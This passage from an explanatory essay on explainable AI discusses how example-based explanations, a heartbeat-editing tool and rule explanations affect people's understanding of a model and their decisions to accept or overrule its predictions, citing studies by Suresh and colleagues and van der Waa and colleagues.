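If *a* is 90% and *b* is 70%, the person is right 78% of the time, less often than if they always followed the model. If an explanation lowers *b* to 50% and leaves *a* unchanged, accuracy rises to 82%, which is better than the model alone. The improvement depends only on how well the person can tell correct predictions from wrong ones. Knowing how the model works can help with this, but so can evidence about the right answer, which similar cases provide whether or not the model used them.

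If the training emails most similar to a flagged message are genuine bills from the same supplier, the recipient can rightly overrule the spam filter without knowing whether it looks for "invoice" or "payment".

People may still think they have learned how the model works. Ten of the 14 participants in the study by Suresh and colleagues explained the network's predictions by features they saw in the neighbours. One said, "It's this elevation and this space that's making it think ventricular." But as with the cats' triangular ears, a shape that the neighbours share is not necessarily the reason the network treated them as similar.

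The editor let participants test such ideas by changing the heartbeat. One guessed that a heartbeat's narrowness explained its classification, stretched it, and saw the neighbours change to normal ones as expected. This is much better evidence about the network than the neighbours alone. Yet the extra knowledge did not visibly improve participants' decisions. They accepted wrong predictions about as often with the editor (50%) as without it (48%), though the study is too small to rule out a benefit and the editor always came last.

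Explanations can also improve understanding without improving decisions. In the insulin experiments, rules slightly improved people's understanding of the system, but people who saw rules made no more correct decisions than those who saw no explanation. Different people took part in the two experiments, so this doesn't prove that anyone understood the system and still followed its bad advice. But researchers can't infer a gain on one measure from a gain on the other. To find out whether an explanation teaches people how a model works, researchers have to ask them what the model will do with new or altered inputs, as van der Waa and colleagues did. The studies in which similar cases improved people's decisions didn't test this.
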